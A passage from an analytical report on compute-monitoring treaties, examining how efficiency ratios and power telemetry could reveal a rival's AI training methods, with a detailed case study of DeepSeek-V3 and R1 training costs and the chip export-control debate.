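The two models also have to be about the same age. If the host trained its model six months after the domestic one, part of the ratio reflects six months of ordinary progress. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, half a year accounts for a factor of 2.4 (the square root of 6), so a measured ratio of 3 shrinks to 1.2. If it improves 20-fold a year, half a year accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the host's recipe is less efficient than a domestic recipe of the same date would be. Training dates are better for this correction than release dates, since a company may hold a finished model back for months. The treaty's meters would show when the host's run took place.

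The estimates from past models all come from years when developers were rapidly increasing compute, and a treaty that capped training runs would end that growth. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled only about every 13 months, with nearly all of the gain coming from the switch to the Transformer. At that slower rate, a threefold advantage equals about 21 months of progress.

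Progress under a cap might be faster than that calculation suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If a treaty capped the size of runs, researchers might look for methods that work well at the permitted size.

Uncertainty in the rate adds to the uncertainty in the ratio. The ratio in the earlier worked example was 3.0, with a range of 1.2 to 7.6. At a rate of 10, a ratio of 3.0 corresponds to a lead of about 6 months. A ratio of 1.2 with a rate of 50 gives about two weeks, and a ratio of 7.6 with a rate of 2 gives nearly three years. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, but a monitoring state that reported a lead of "six months" without a range would be claiming far more precision than it had.

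## What the ratio reveals about the training recipe

A high efficiency ratio can come from better training methods or from compute that went into the host's model outside the run the monitoring state counted.

Leaving out some of the host's compute makes the ratio too high, and leaving out some of the domestic company's makes it too low. If the counts miss something on both sides, the errors partly cancel:

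measured ratio = full-cost ratio × (host's full compute ÷ host's counted compute) ÷ (domestic full compute ÷ domestic counted compute)

Suppose the measured ratio is 3, and the monitoring state counted 10^25 FLOP for the host's model. The host also spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on data preparation and later training, so its full compute was 1.5 times the counted figure. The domestic company's full compute was 1.2 times its counted figure. The full-cost ratio is then 3 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 2.4.

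Where the missing compute shows up, if it shows up at all, depends on what made the host's model so good:

| Possible cause of a high ratio | Where its compute appears in the telemetry | Effect of leaving it out on the host's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better architecture or optimizer | In the final run, with the experiments behind it as earlier jobs | None, since the ratio excludes experiments by definition |
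| Better data | As separate jobs if models did the filtering, and nowhere if people did the work | Too high if the filtering was expensive |
| Distillation | The student model's training appears, but the teacher's may be an old job or in another country | Too high, sometimes by a large factor |
| Synthetic data | As text generation, wherever the generating model runs | Too high |
| Reinforcement learning after the main run | As a later job that mixes generation and training | Too high, so far by a small factor |
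| Reward models | As separate training and generation jobs | Too high, by an unknown amount |

### Better methods and better data

When a rival trains models more efficiently, better data may explain more of the gain than a new architecture or optimizer. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model recipes and datasets from different years and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 model recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 one (OLMo 2) cut it by a factor of 3.7.

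Patel and Han still think the work on models mattered, mainly because it made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable as models grew. An advance of this kind might not raise the efficiency ratio. The host would train a bigger model than it could before, and the monitoring state would record more compute.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) likewise argues from experience in the field that better data matters more than most recent changes to architectures and optimizers. Epoch AI finds this plausible because architectures have changed so little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. The visible differences between the two designs don't seem nearly large enough to explain that.

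Monitoring compute misses some of the work that goes into training data. Companies pay people to write and check training examples, and according to Epoch AI, one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. A host that bought better examples than its rivals would be more efficient in FLOP, but the compute measurements wouldn't include what it paid for the examples.

Other work on data uses a lot of compute. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites reported efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times from curating, filtering and generating data, and argues that open projects should use at least 80% of their development compute for this work. At 80%, a project would use four times as much compute on data as on training, so a meter on the training run would record only a fifth of the total. If the data made training 6 to 9 times as efficient,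 the gain for the first model would be only 1.2 to 1.8 times once the compute used on data was counted. The gain would grow with each later model trained on the same data, which is one of Idahl's reasons for the recommendation.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation can distort the ratio more than any other factor in the table. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) points out that distillation involves three separate computations: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student on those outputs. Rules for counting training compute typically include only the student's training.

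DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. If the monitoring state counted only DistilBERT's training, it would get an efficiency ratio of about 33, before correcting for the small loss of ability. Adding BERT's training would bring the total to 103% of BERT's compute and lower the ratio to just under 1.

Which figure is more useful depends on the question. A company that already owns the teacher can make the student with 3% of the compute and reuse the teacher for other students. But a rival that copied the student's recipe without a teacher would achieve a ratio far below 33. The second figure is a much more accurate measure of how good the host's methods are. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their dataset for a similar reason, because compute from outside the final run might obscure the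 relationship between a model's training compute and its capability.

If the teacher belongs to the host's own company, its training run is probably in the treaty's records. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. If the teacher belongs to a foreign company, its training won't appear in the host's telemetry, and its outputs reach the host as ordinary text. The monitoring state might still find evidence if the teacher belongs to one of its own companies, which could check whether any customer had requested an unusually large number of answers.

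Even the student's training can use too little compute to be noticed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models using about 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass through that data. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization could do this in about a day and a half, and a cluster of that size falls just below the registration threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A host could therefore train a base model on monitored hardware and distill into it on an unregistered cluster. The monitored compute would include almost all of the student's own training, but much of the student's ability would have come from the teacher.

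The size of the apparent gain depends on the test. The smallest of these Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a math benchmark where R1 scored 97%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 34% against R1's 72%. Epoch AI finds compute savings of several orders of magnitude on the math benchmark but only several-fold on the science questions, and it tentatively estimates several-fold savings across a broad range of abilities. A monitoring state that relied mainly on math tests could mistake distillation for a major advance in training.

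Synthetic data is text that a model has generated for use in training. As in distillation, a strong model can pass on some of its ability, but the new model learns only from the finished text, without seeing the probabilities that the older model gave to other possible words. (Many people now call both distillation.) For phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its heavy use of synthetic data, Epoch AI puts the compute for generating that data at about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Leaving it out would make the ratio too high by a factor of about 1.3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the data, and the factor doesn't include the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o.

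Rules differ on whether training compute includes the generation of synthetic data. The EU's AI Act includes it, the US executive order that Joe Biden signed didn't, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates. A monitoring state that compared the host's declared figure with a published estimate for the domestic model could easily be comparing totals that cover different things. The boundary is also getting harder to draw. To train Kimi K2, a 2025 model, Moonshot used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules, and it isn't obvious which of those computations should count toward Kimi K2's total.

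### Reinforcement learning and reward models

After pre-training, a developer can have a model attempt problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. This method, reinforcement learning, made reasoning models possible. It usually runs in a data center that a treaty would cover, so its compute should appear in the telemetry, though perhaps weeks after pre-training and at another site.

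The published examples show large gains from little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which Epoch thinks is probably based on GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a math benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a math competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

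Failing to count this stage would therefore have made the ratio too high by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. But counting it correctly wouldn't make the ratio easier to interpret. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 3, a rise from 48% to 77% equals 0.43 units of capability. With k = 0.168, matching that gain under the old recipe would have taken 13 times as much compute. A host that was the only one to use reinforcement learning in this way could have a ratio above 10 even if its pre-training were ordinary. Part of o1's gain also came from reasoning longer before it answers.

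Leaving out reasoning training may matter more now. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, because it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. If the two are equal, leaving out reasoning training doubles the ratio.

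Reinforcement learning often depends on a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's attempts. Developers may generate millions of responses to train one, and the quality of its scores limits how much the main model can learn. After an OpenAI system won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's researchers gave much of the credit to a "universal verifier" and to reward models. Epoch AI calls the investment substantial but gives no figure. A company can reuse a good reward model for several releases, so even a monitoring state with complete records would need a rule for dividing the compute used to build it among them.

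### Telling generation from training

Four of the causes in the table can involve a lot of text generation: distillation, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reward models. A new optimizer doesn't need any, so the monitoring state could narrow the list if it could see how a project divided its chip time between generation and training.

Training and text generation have different patterns of power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through the same step together and then pause to exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), these pauses come every few seconds and can cut a large cluster's load by 80–95% in a fraction of a second. Text generation is less regular. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes chips that shift quickly between reading prompts, which takes a lot of computation; generating tokens, which draws less power;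 and waiting. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models generation as having no characteristic frequency, unlike training, whose steps repeat at a steady rate.

The difference in power draw between training and answering requests should be clearer for a whole building than for a single server. Servers that answer separate requests don't rise and fall together, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* predicts that their combined fluctuations grow only with the square root of their number. Ten thousand independent servers would draw 10,000 times as much power as one but fluctuate only about 100 times as much. In training, the chips' power draw rises and falls together, so their fluctuations add up.

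So far, the experiments are much smaller. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier distinguished training from text generation and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used one H200, with a small model of 168 million parameters. This study gave its detector only examples of declared work (token generation and idle time). The detector then flagged every five-second window of openly run training in one set of recordings. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged only 0.6% of token generation and 0.1% of idle time. Neither result shows how well such detection would work on a cluster where thousands of chips share several jobs.

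Suppose the method did work at that scale. The monitoring state might see one of these patterns around a large run:

- **Weeks of generation before the run.** The host may have been making synthetic data or collecting the outputs of its own teacher model. It may also have been using a model to grade and filter text.
- **Generation and training mixed together after the run.** This would suggest reinforcement learning, and the chip-hours would give a rough idea of how much.
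- **Very little generation.** The advantage would then more likely come from the architecture, the optimizer or human-made data, or from a teacher that somebody else ran.

Serving customers also involves generating text, so the monitoring state would have to distinguish that from text generation for training, perhaps by checking how much traffic left the building. It would also have to convert each activity to FLOP separately, since an hour of token generation usually involves far fewer operations than an hour of training on the same chip. It would need readings many times a second, because hourly averages would hide these patterns.

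### Experiments before a large run

Companies test ideas on small models before they commit to an expensive run, and according to Epoch AI, experiments account for most of the compute that AI companies use. Meters on individual servers would record many of these tests, and the pattern of runs could hint at their purpose, though it wouldn't identify the idea being tested. A series of steadily larger runs probably means a team is predicting how a recipe will scale. Many runs of equal size suggest a comparison of variants, and short jobs on many chips suggest a test of how to spread the work across them.

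Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives some sense of what such experiments would look like to a meter. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the original publication and, where possible, added up the compute for every model its developers had trained. The results vary enormously:

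| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used in development | Peak speed of the hardware, in trillion FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaced older architectures for text | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | Computes the same results with less memory traffic | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| FP8-LM | Trains with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10^23 | 15,824 |
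| DeepSeekMoE | A mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10^23 | Not listed |
| Multi-token prediction (original paper) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not listed |

The original experiments for the Transformer, probably the most important item on the list, needed very little compute. A single H100 at 40% utilization could repeat all of them in a little over a day. Nobody could have picked them out using a power meter at the edge of a data center.

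For 24 of the 36 innovations, the reported experiments took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to review a run. Larger programs would be easier to notice, but the eleven innovations that took between 6 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP include at least one from each of Barnett's six categories: architecture, data, cheaper computation, scaling laws, large-scale training and training methods. A monitoring state that noticed 10^23 FLOP of experiments in the months before a big run would therefore know that the host had been testing something, but not which kind of innovation.

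The efficiency ratio is slightly better at ruling innovations out. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to earlier methods. They produce the same model faster or with less memory, so they save chip-hours but generally don't reduce the number of operations needed. Three more let chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which also leaves the operation count unchanged if the treaty counts an operation the same in every format. These 16 should have little or no effect on a ratio measured in FLOP. If a host suddenly needed half as many chip-hours but its ratio in FLOP stayed the same, an innovation like these would be a good guess.

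The other 20 include the Transformer, removing duplicate text from the training data, and new rules for choosing a model's size. Some of them probably have little effect on the ratio either. Grouped-query attention, for example, mainly reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. The rest can all raise the ratio, and a single number isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

The list covers only pre-training and leaves out anything that closed companies kept secret, which is what a rival would most like to identify. Barnett also counted only published experiments, so the true totals, including failed attempts, were higher. Among the innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028, and the experiments behind it will be much harder to hide.

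### Which ideas outsiders can see

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists several properties that affect how hard a technique is to keep secret. One is observability, which is how easily outsiders can detect or infer the technique from a system's behavior or other external signals. Reasoning models were highly observable because anyone who used one could see that it worked through a problem before answering, and competitors could try to build the same thing. A small training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model is at the other extreme. Architectures fall in between, since an outsider can sometimes infer part of one from a model's test results, outputs and response times.

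A compute reading is another external signal, so a monitoring treaty can make some techniques more observable than they were. A monitoring state can use the efficiency ratio to estimate how much the host's unseen ideas help in total, but it learns almost nothing about what they are. Someone who tries a reasoning model, by contrast, learns what the new idea is and gets some impression of how much it helps.

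Many individual tricks would still be undetectable. A single comparison is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, so it couldn't detect a secret trick that saved a host 20% of its compute, and the host wouldn't lose much by being metered. A ratio exposes only techniques with very large effects, or collections of smaller improvements built up over years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a technique remains uniquely valuable its shelf life, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon another group finds it independently. A ratio could shorten a secret technique's shelf life if it led rivals to look for the technique.

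### Does it help to know that an advance exists?

People often argue that the hardest part of a discovery is the uncertainty about whether there is anything to find. Once researchers know that a problem has a solution, they will spend more on it and give up less easily. If this is right, a host has reason to worry about the ratio even when it reveals nothing about the method.

There is some evidence for the idea in AI. Epoch AI calls it the "four minute mile" effect and gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in only seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

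Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found something similar for GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI announced in 2020. In the cases it studied, publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up work on similar models more than any other factor did. DeepMind and Google seem to have been held back mainly by not realizing how useful such a model would be and how predictably models would improve with size. This is the best example for the host's side of the argument, because what these labs lacked was a belief about what was possible.

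But in all three cases, the followers knew far more than the fact that an advance existed. Those following GPT-3 could see what it did and knew that its developers had made a language model much larger. The academic team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, though not the details. Users of o1 could watch it take time to think. An efficiency ratio contains no such clue. It is as if OpenAI had announced in 2024 only that it could match its older models with a tenth of the compute, and had never let anyone use o1.

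Knowing about an advance also doesn't remove the cost of reproducing it. Rethink Priorities found that access to compute was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by expertise. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with much less compute than the leading American ones, still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. If knowing about other companies' successes were enough to reproduce them, MiniMax and Zhipu could have skipped most of those experiments.

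A rival may learn little from a modest ratio. If efficiency improves about tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, every company should expect a recipe three times as efficient as its own to exist within six months, and its researchers are already looking for one. A ratio of 30 would be more informative, because it would put the host about a year and a half ahead and show that much larger gains were available than most people had assumed. But the host might simply have distilled a stronger model, in which case a government that ordered its laboratories to search for a new architecture would waste a great deal of effort.

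The evidence seems to support a fairly weak version of the claim that learning an advance exists helps rivals. It helps most when the advance is surprising and rivals have some idea where to look. A ratio alone can show them that there is a surprising advance, but not where to look. The risk to the host is greater if the same telemetry shows that it used as much compute to generate text before the run as on the run itself, because rivals then have something specific to try.

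## What the DeepSeek cost dispute shows

Early in 2025, investors, officials and rival companies tried to work out how efficiently a Chinese company had trained its latest model. They had a published compute figure and public test scores, but no treaty and no meter. The company was DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it had released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone can download. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training:

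| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The $2 is an assumed rental price. *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers. The $5.576 million is therefore the number of chip-hours multiplied by that assumed price, and nobody paid that sum.

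DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Its report describes some of those experiments, in which DeepSeek trained eight smaller models to test two of its techniques. Four had 2.4 billion active parameters and four had 20.9 billion. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the eight runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11% as much as the final run. This estimate covers only the experiments that DeepSeek chose to present in two tables.

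### Checking the figures against each other

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. A monitoring state could check the published figures in four steps:

1. Six operations for each of 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
3. Each chip therefore performed about 343 trillion necessary operations per second.
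4. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 computes as fast as the H100 and differs in its slower network connections. On that basis, utilization was 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, so the real utilization was somewhere between the two values, neither of which would be unusual for a large run. A utilization of 90% would have given the monitoring state good reason to think that DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours. The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are also consistent with DeepSeek's report of using 2,048 chips for less than two months, since that many chips would take 54 days.

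This check can't detect every false figure. Dario Amodei points out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had really used 30 trillion tokens and 5.4 million chip-hours, and had roughly halved both numbers for publication, the published figures would still imply 35% utilization and look just as consistent.

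With a meter on the cluster, the monitoring state would know the chip-hours but would have to guess how much computation the chips did per hour. If it assumed 25–50% of the 16-bit peak, it would get 2.4 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes the true figure. If it learned that the run used 8-bit arithmetic and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak, it would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the true figure, which would make DeepSeek's training recipe look less than half as efficient as it was.

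### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient comparison because Meta also published its training figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size, token count and training compute, and Meta has reported that the run took about 30.8 million H100-hours.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
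| Parameters used on each token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 30.8 million | 11.6 |
| Operations per chip per second | 343 trillion | 343 trillion | 1.0 |

DeepSeek tested V3 and Llama itself, before any post-training and under the same conditions. V3 scored higher on all nine code and math benchmarks, including a competition math test (62% to 49%). It also scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects (87% to 84%). Llama scored higher on several tests of reading and common sense, including the harder of two reading exams (57% to 51%).

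If the two models were equally capable, DeepSeek's recipe was 11.5 times as efficient as Meta's. This ratio is very sensitive to that assumption. If V3 were 0.1 units weaker on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the ratio would fall to about 6, and if V3 were 0.1 units stronger, the ratio would rise to about 21.

Nearly all of the ratio comes from the first row of the table. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts. Meta knew about this design but chose a conventional one because it expected training to be more stable. Anyone who downloads the two models can see this difference, so a monitoring state that calculated a ratio of 11.5 would have learned very little about DeepSeek's secrets. It might have learned more about Meta, since Llama 3.1 405B probably used compute inefficiently.

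The choice of tests also matters. DeepSeek had increased the share of math and programming in its training data, and V3's lead was largest on those subjects. Llama was very slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a varied collection of text. So the comparison partly measures what each company wanted its model to be good at.

The last row of the table is more surprising, because it shows that DeepSeek's chips performed no more of the necessary operations per second than Meta's did. DeepSeek is famous for its engineering, and it used 8-bit arithmetic, which can be up to twice as fast as Meta's 16-bit arithmetic. But a mixture of experts is harder to run at full speed because the chips have to send each token to whichever chips hold the right experts, and the H800's connections are slow. DeepSeek's engineers presumably recovered most of the speed lost to those two handicaps. Their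 work reduced the chip-hours the run needed, but that saving doesn't appear in an efficiency ratio measured in FLOP.

### One run and a whole company

DeepSeek published the cost figure with V3 on December 26, about a month before markets reacted to it. On January 20 it released its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek's app then reached the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and US markets fell. Nvidia's share price dropped about 17%. Amodei called that reaction baffling, because companies that can train more efficiently tend to spend the savings on better models.

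Many people read the figure as the price of catching up with American AI. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which implies that those models cost about $280 million each. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3. Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, wrote that the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20–40 million, Sonnet cost about 4 to 7 times as much as V3.

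Other comparisons set DeepSeek's $6 million against the billions that American companies spend in total. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. That seems unfair to DeepSeek, which had plainly stated the exclusion, but it was a fair complaint about how people were using the number.

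Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. By that estimate, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the fleet.

The $1.6 billion covers servers that will train many models, and some of them run High-Flyer's trading or answer users' questions, so it isn't the "true cost" of V3. SemiAnalysis also based the estimate on industry sources it didn't name. Amodei used the same reported chip count but stressed that nobody could be certain of it. If the count is right, DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as a major American AI company, so its total spending was not vastly different.

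*DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's April 2025 testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, makes much the same argument. Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that V3's $5.576 million left out hundreds of experiments, so it was wrong to compare it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies need to develop a model. He also said that the figure left out post-training. It does include some, as the table at the start shows, but the two stages after pre-training account for only 4% of the chip-hours, so the mistake hardly affects his argument.

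### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Even a like-for-like cost comparison doesn't show whether V3 was unusually efficient for its date. Amodei argued that it wasn't, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. By then, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost 3 to 4 times less. V3 was somewhat weaker, and Amodei estimated that this difference accounted for another factor of 2 in cost. A model like V3 could therefore cost 8 times less than the American models of a year earlier and still be on trend. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend "at best".

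The conclusion depends on the exact cost of Sonnet, which Amodei didn't give. He describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, that gap accounts for a 2.2- to 3.2-fold difference in cost, and doubling it to allow for V3's weaker performance gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million, a little behind at $20 million, and a little ahead at $40 million.

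The same model looks extraordinary when Llama is the baseline. The two releases are five months apart, so a fourfold annual trend explains a factor of 1.8 of the 11.5-fold difference and leaves a factor of more than 6 unexplained. A monitoring state whose best-documented domestic model was Llama could have concluded that DeepSeek had made a breakthrough. With access to Anthropic's records, it might have seen ordinary progress.

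Amodei had reasons to play down V3, since he runs a competing company and advocates stricter chip controls. But Patel and colleagues reached a similar view from outside. They compared V3 with GPT-4o, which was seven months older, and found the saving unsurprising at the usual pace of progress. They also credited DeepSeek with reaching that combination of cost and ability first. Amodei acknowledged that V3 contained real innovations, and considered it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. The evidence fits a company at the front of the normal trend much better than one far ahead of it.

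### R1's cost

DeepSeek gave no compute figure for R1 in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because the figure would show that the company had more chips than it had suggested. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, finally gave a cost of $294,000.

The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours, for a total of 147,000. This is only 5% of the total for V3, so it doesn't support the idea that DeepSeek was hiding a huge run. But the $294,000 doesn't cover DeepSeek's earlier tests of its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

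News coverage then repeated January's confusion on a smaller scale. CTV News carried a report that R1 had cost $294,000 to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this figure excluded the roughly $6 million spent on V3, the pre-trained model that R1 starts from. Together, V3 and R1 took 2.94 million chip-hours, or $5.87 million at the same rental price.

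The disclosure also allows a check on an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, which would put the reinforcement learning at 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero could supply 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP if every chip ran at its full 8-bit peak the whole time. The estimate would therefore require 91% utilization, which is far above what real training achieves, and reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently than pre-training. Either the estimate is several times too high or the reported chip-hours are too low, and a reading from the cluster would have shown which.

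### Where the training data came from

DeepSeek was also accused of training on the answers of American models. Patel and colleagues wrote that part of its data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, whose terms of service forbid this use of their answers. Amodei took no position on the reports.

DeepSeek answered in the updated R1 paper that V3's pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But it said it had noticed that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. It specifically denied deliberately adding OpenAI's text in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

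If this is true, the distillation was accidental, and other companies that collect text from the web will have had some of it too, though perhaps in different amounts. Meta's data for Llama 3 stopped at the end of 2023, and the web has presumably gained many AI-written answers since then. Some of V3's advantage over Llama could come from that difference in dates, but nobody has published a measurement.

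DeepSeek also distilled from its own model, using an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3's post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for that stage can't include the compute used to train that version of R1. The omission is small, since adding all of R1's later reported chip-hours would raise V3's total by about 5%. It also doesn't affect the comparison with Llama, because those tests used the versions of both models from before post-training.

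### Opposite conclusions about chip controls

In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and by the time V3 appeared it had tightened the rules several times. People drew at least four different lessons from DeepSeek about whether this was working:

- **The controls had failed.** Allen described this as a common view among commentators in both countries, often joined to the claim that powerful AI doesn't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Allen saw some merit in the first part and rejected the second.
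- **The controls had backfired.** On this view, scarcity forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Fortune (2026) made the case when DeepSeek released its next generation of models, and quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the same effect. Nvidia, of course, would like to sell more chips to China.
- **The controls leaked.** In April 2025 the leaders of a House committee on China wrote to Nvidia that DeepSeek's success "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist", according to Mondaq. They asked for a list of customers.
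- **The controls mattered more than ever.** Amodei argued that any gain in efficiency makes each chip more valuable. Companies would use DeepSeek's ideas to train better models for the same billions, and the country with millions of chips would still win.

Everyone could test the model, so the disagreement was about what had gone into it. People who accepted the 2.8 million chip-hours and compared them with inflated American costs concluded that DeepSeek was remarkably efficient. The House committee assumed a level of efficiency and inferred from the model's ability that DeepSeek might have chips it shouldn't have. A monitoring state does the reverse, using the compute it has monitored and the model's performance to infer efficiency.

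The type of chip also mattered because of export law. The first export rules limited chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia reduced only the connection speed to make the H800, which it could legally sell to China until the government closed the gap in October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the twelve months before that change exceeded $9 billion. The H100 was never legal to sell there, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie if it had used any. Allen cited the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's techniques make sense only for chips with slow connections, which suggests that DeepSeek did train on H800s. Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

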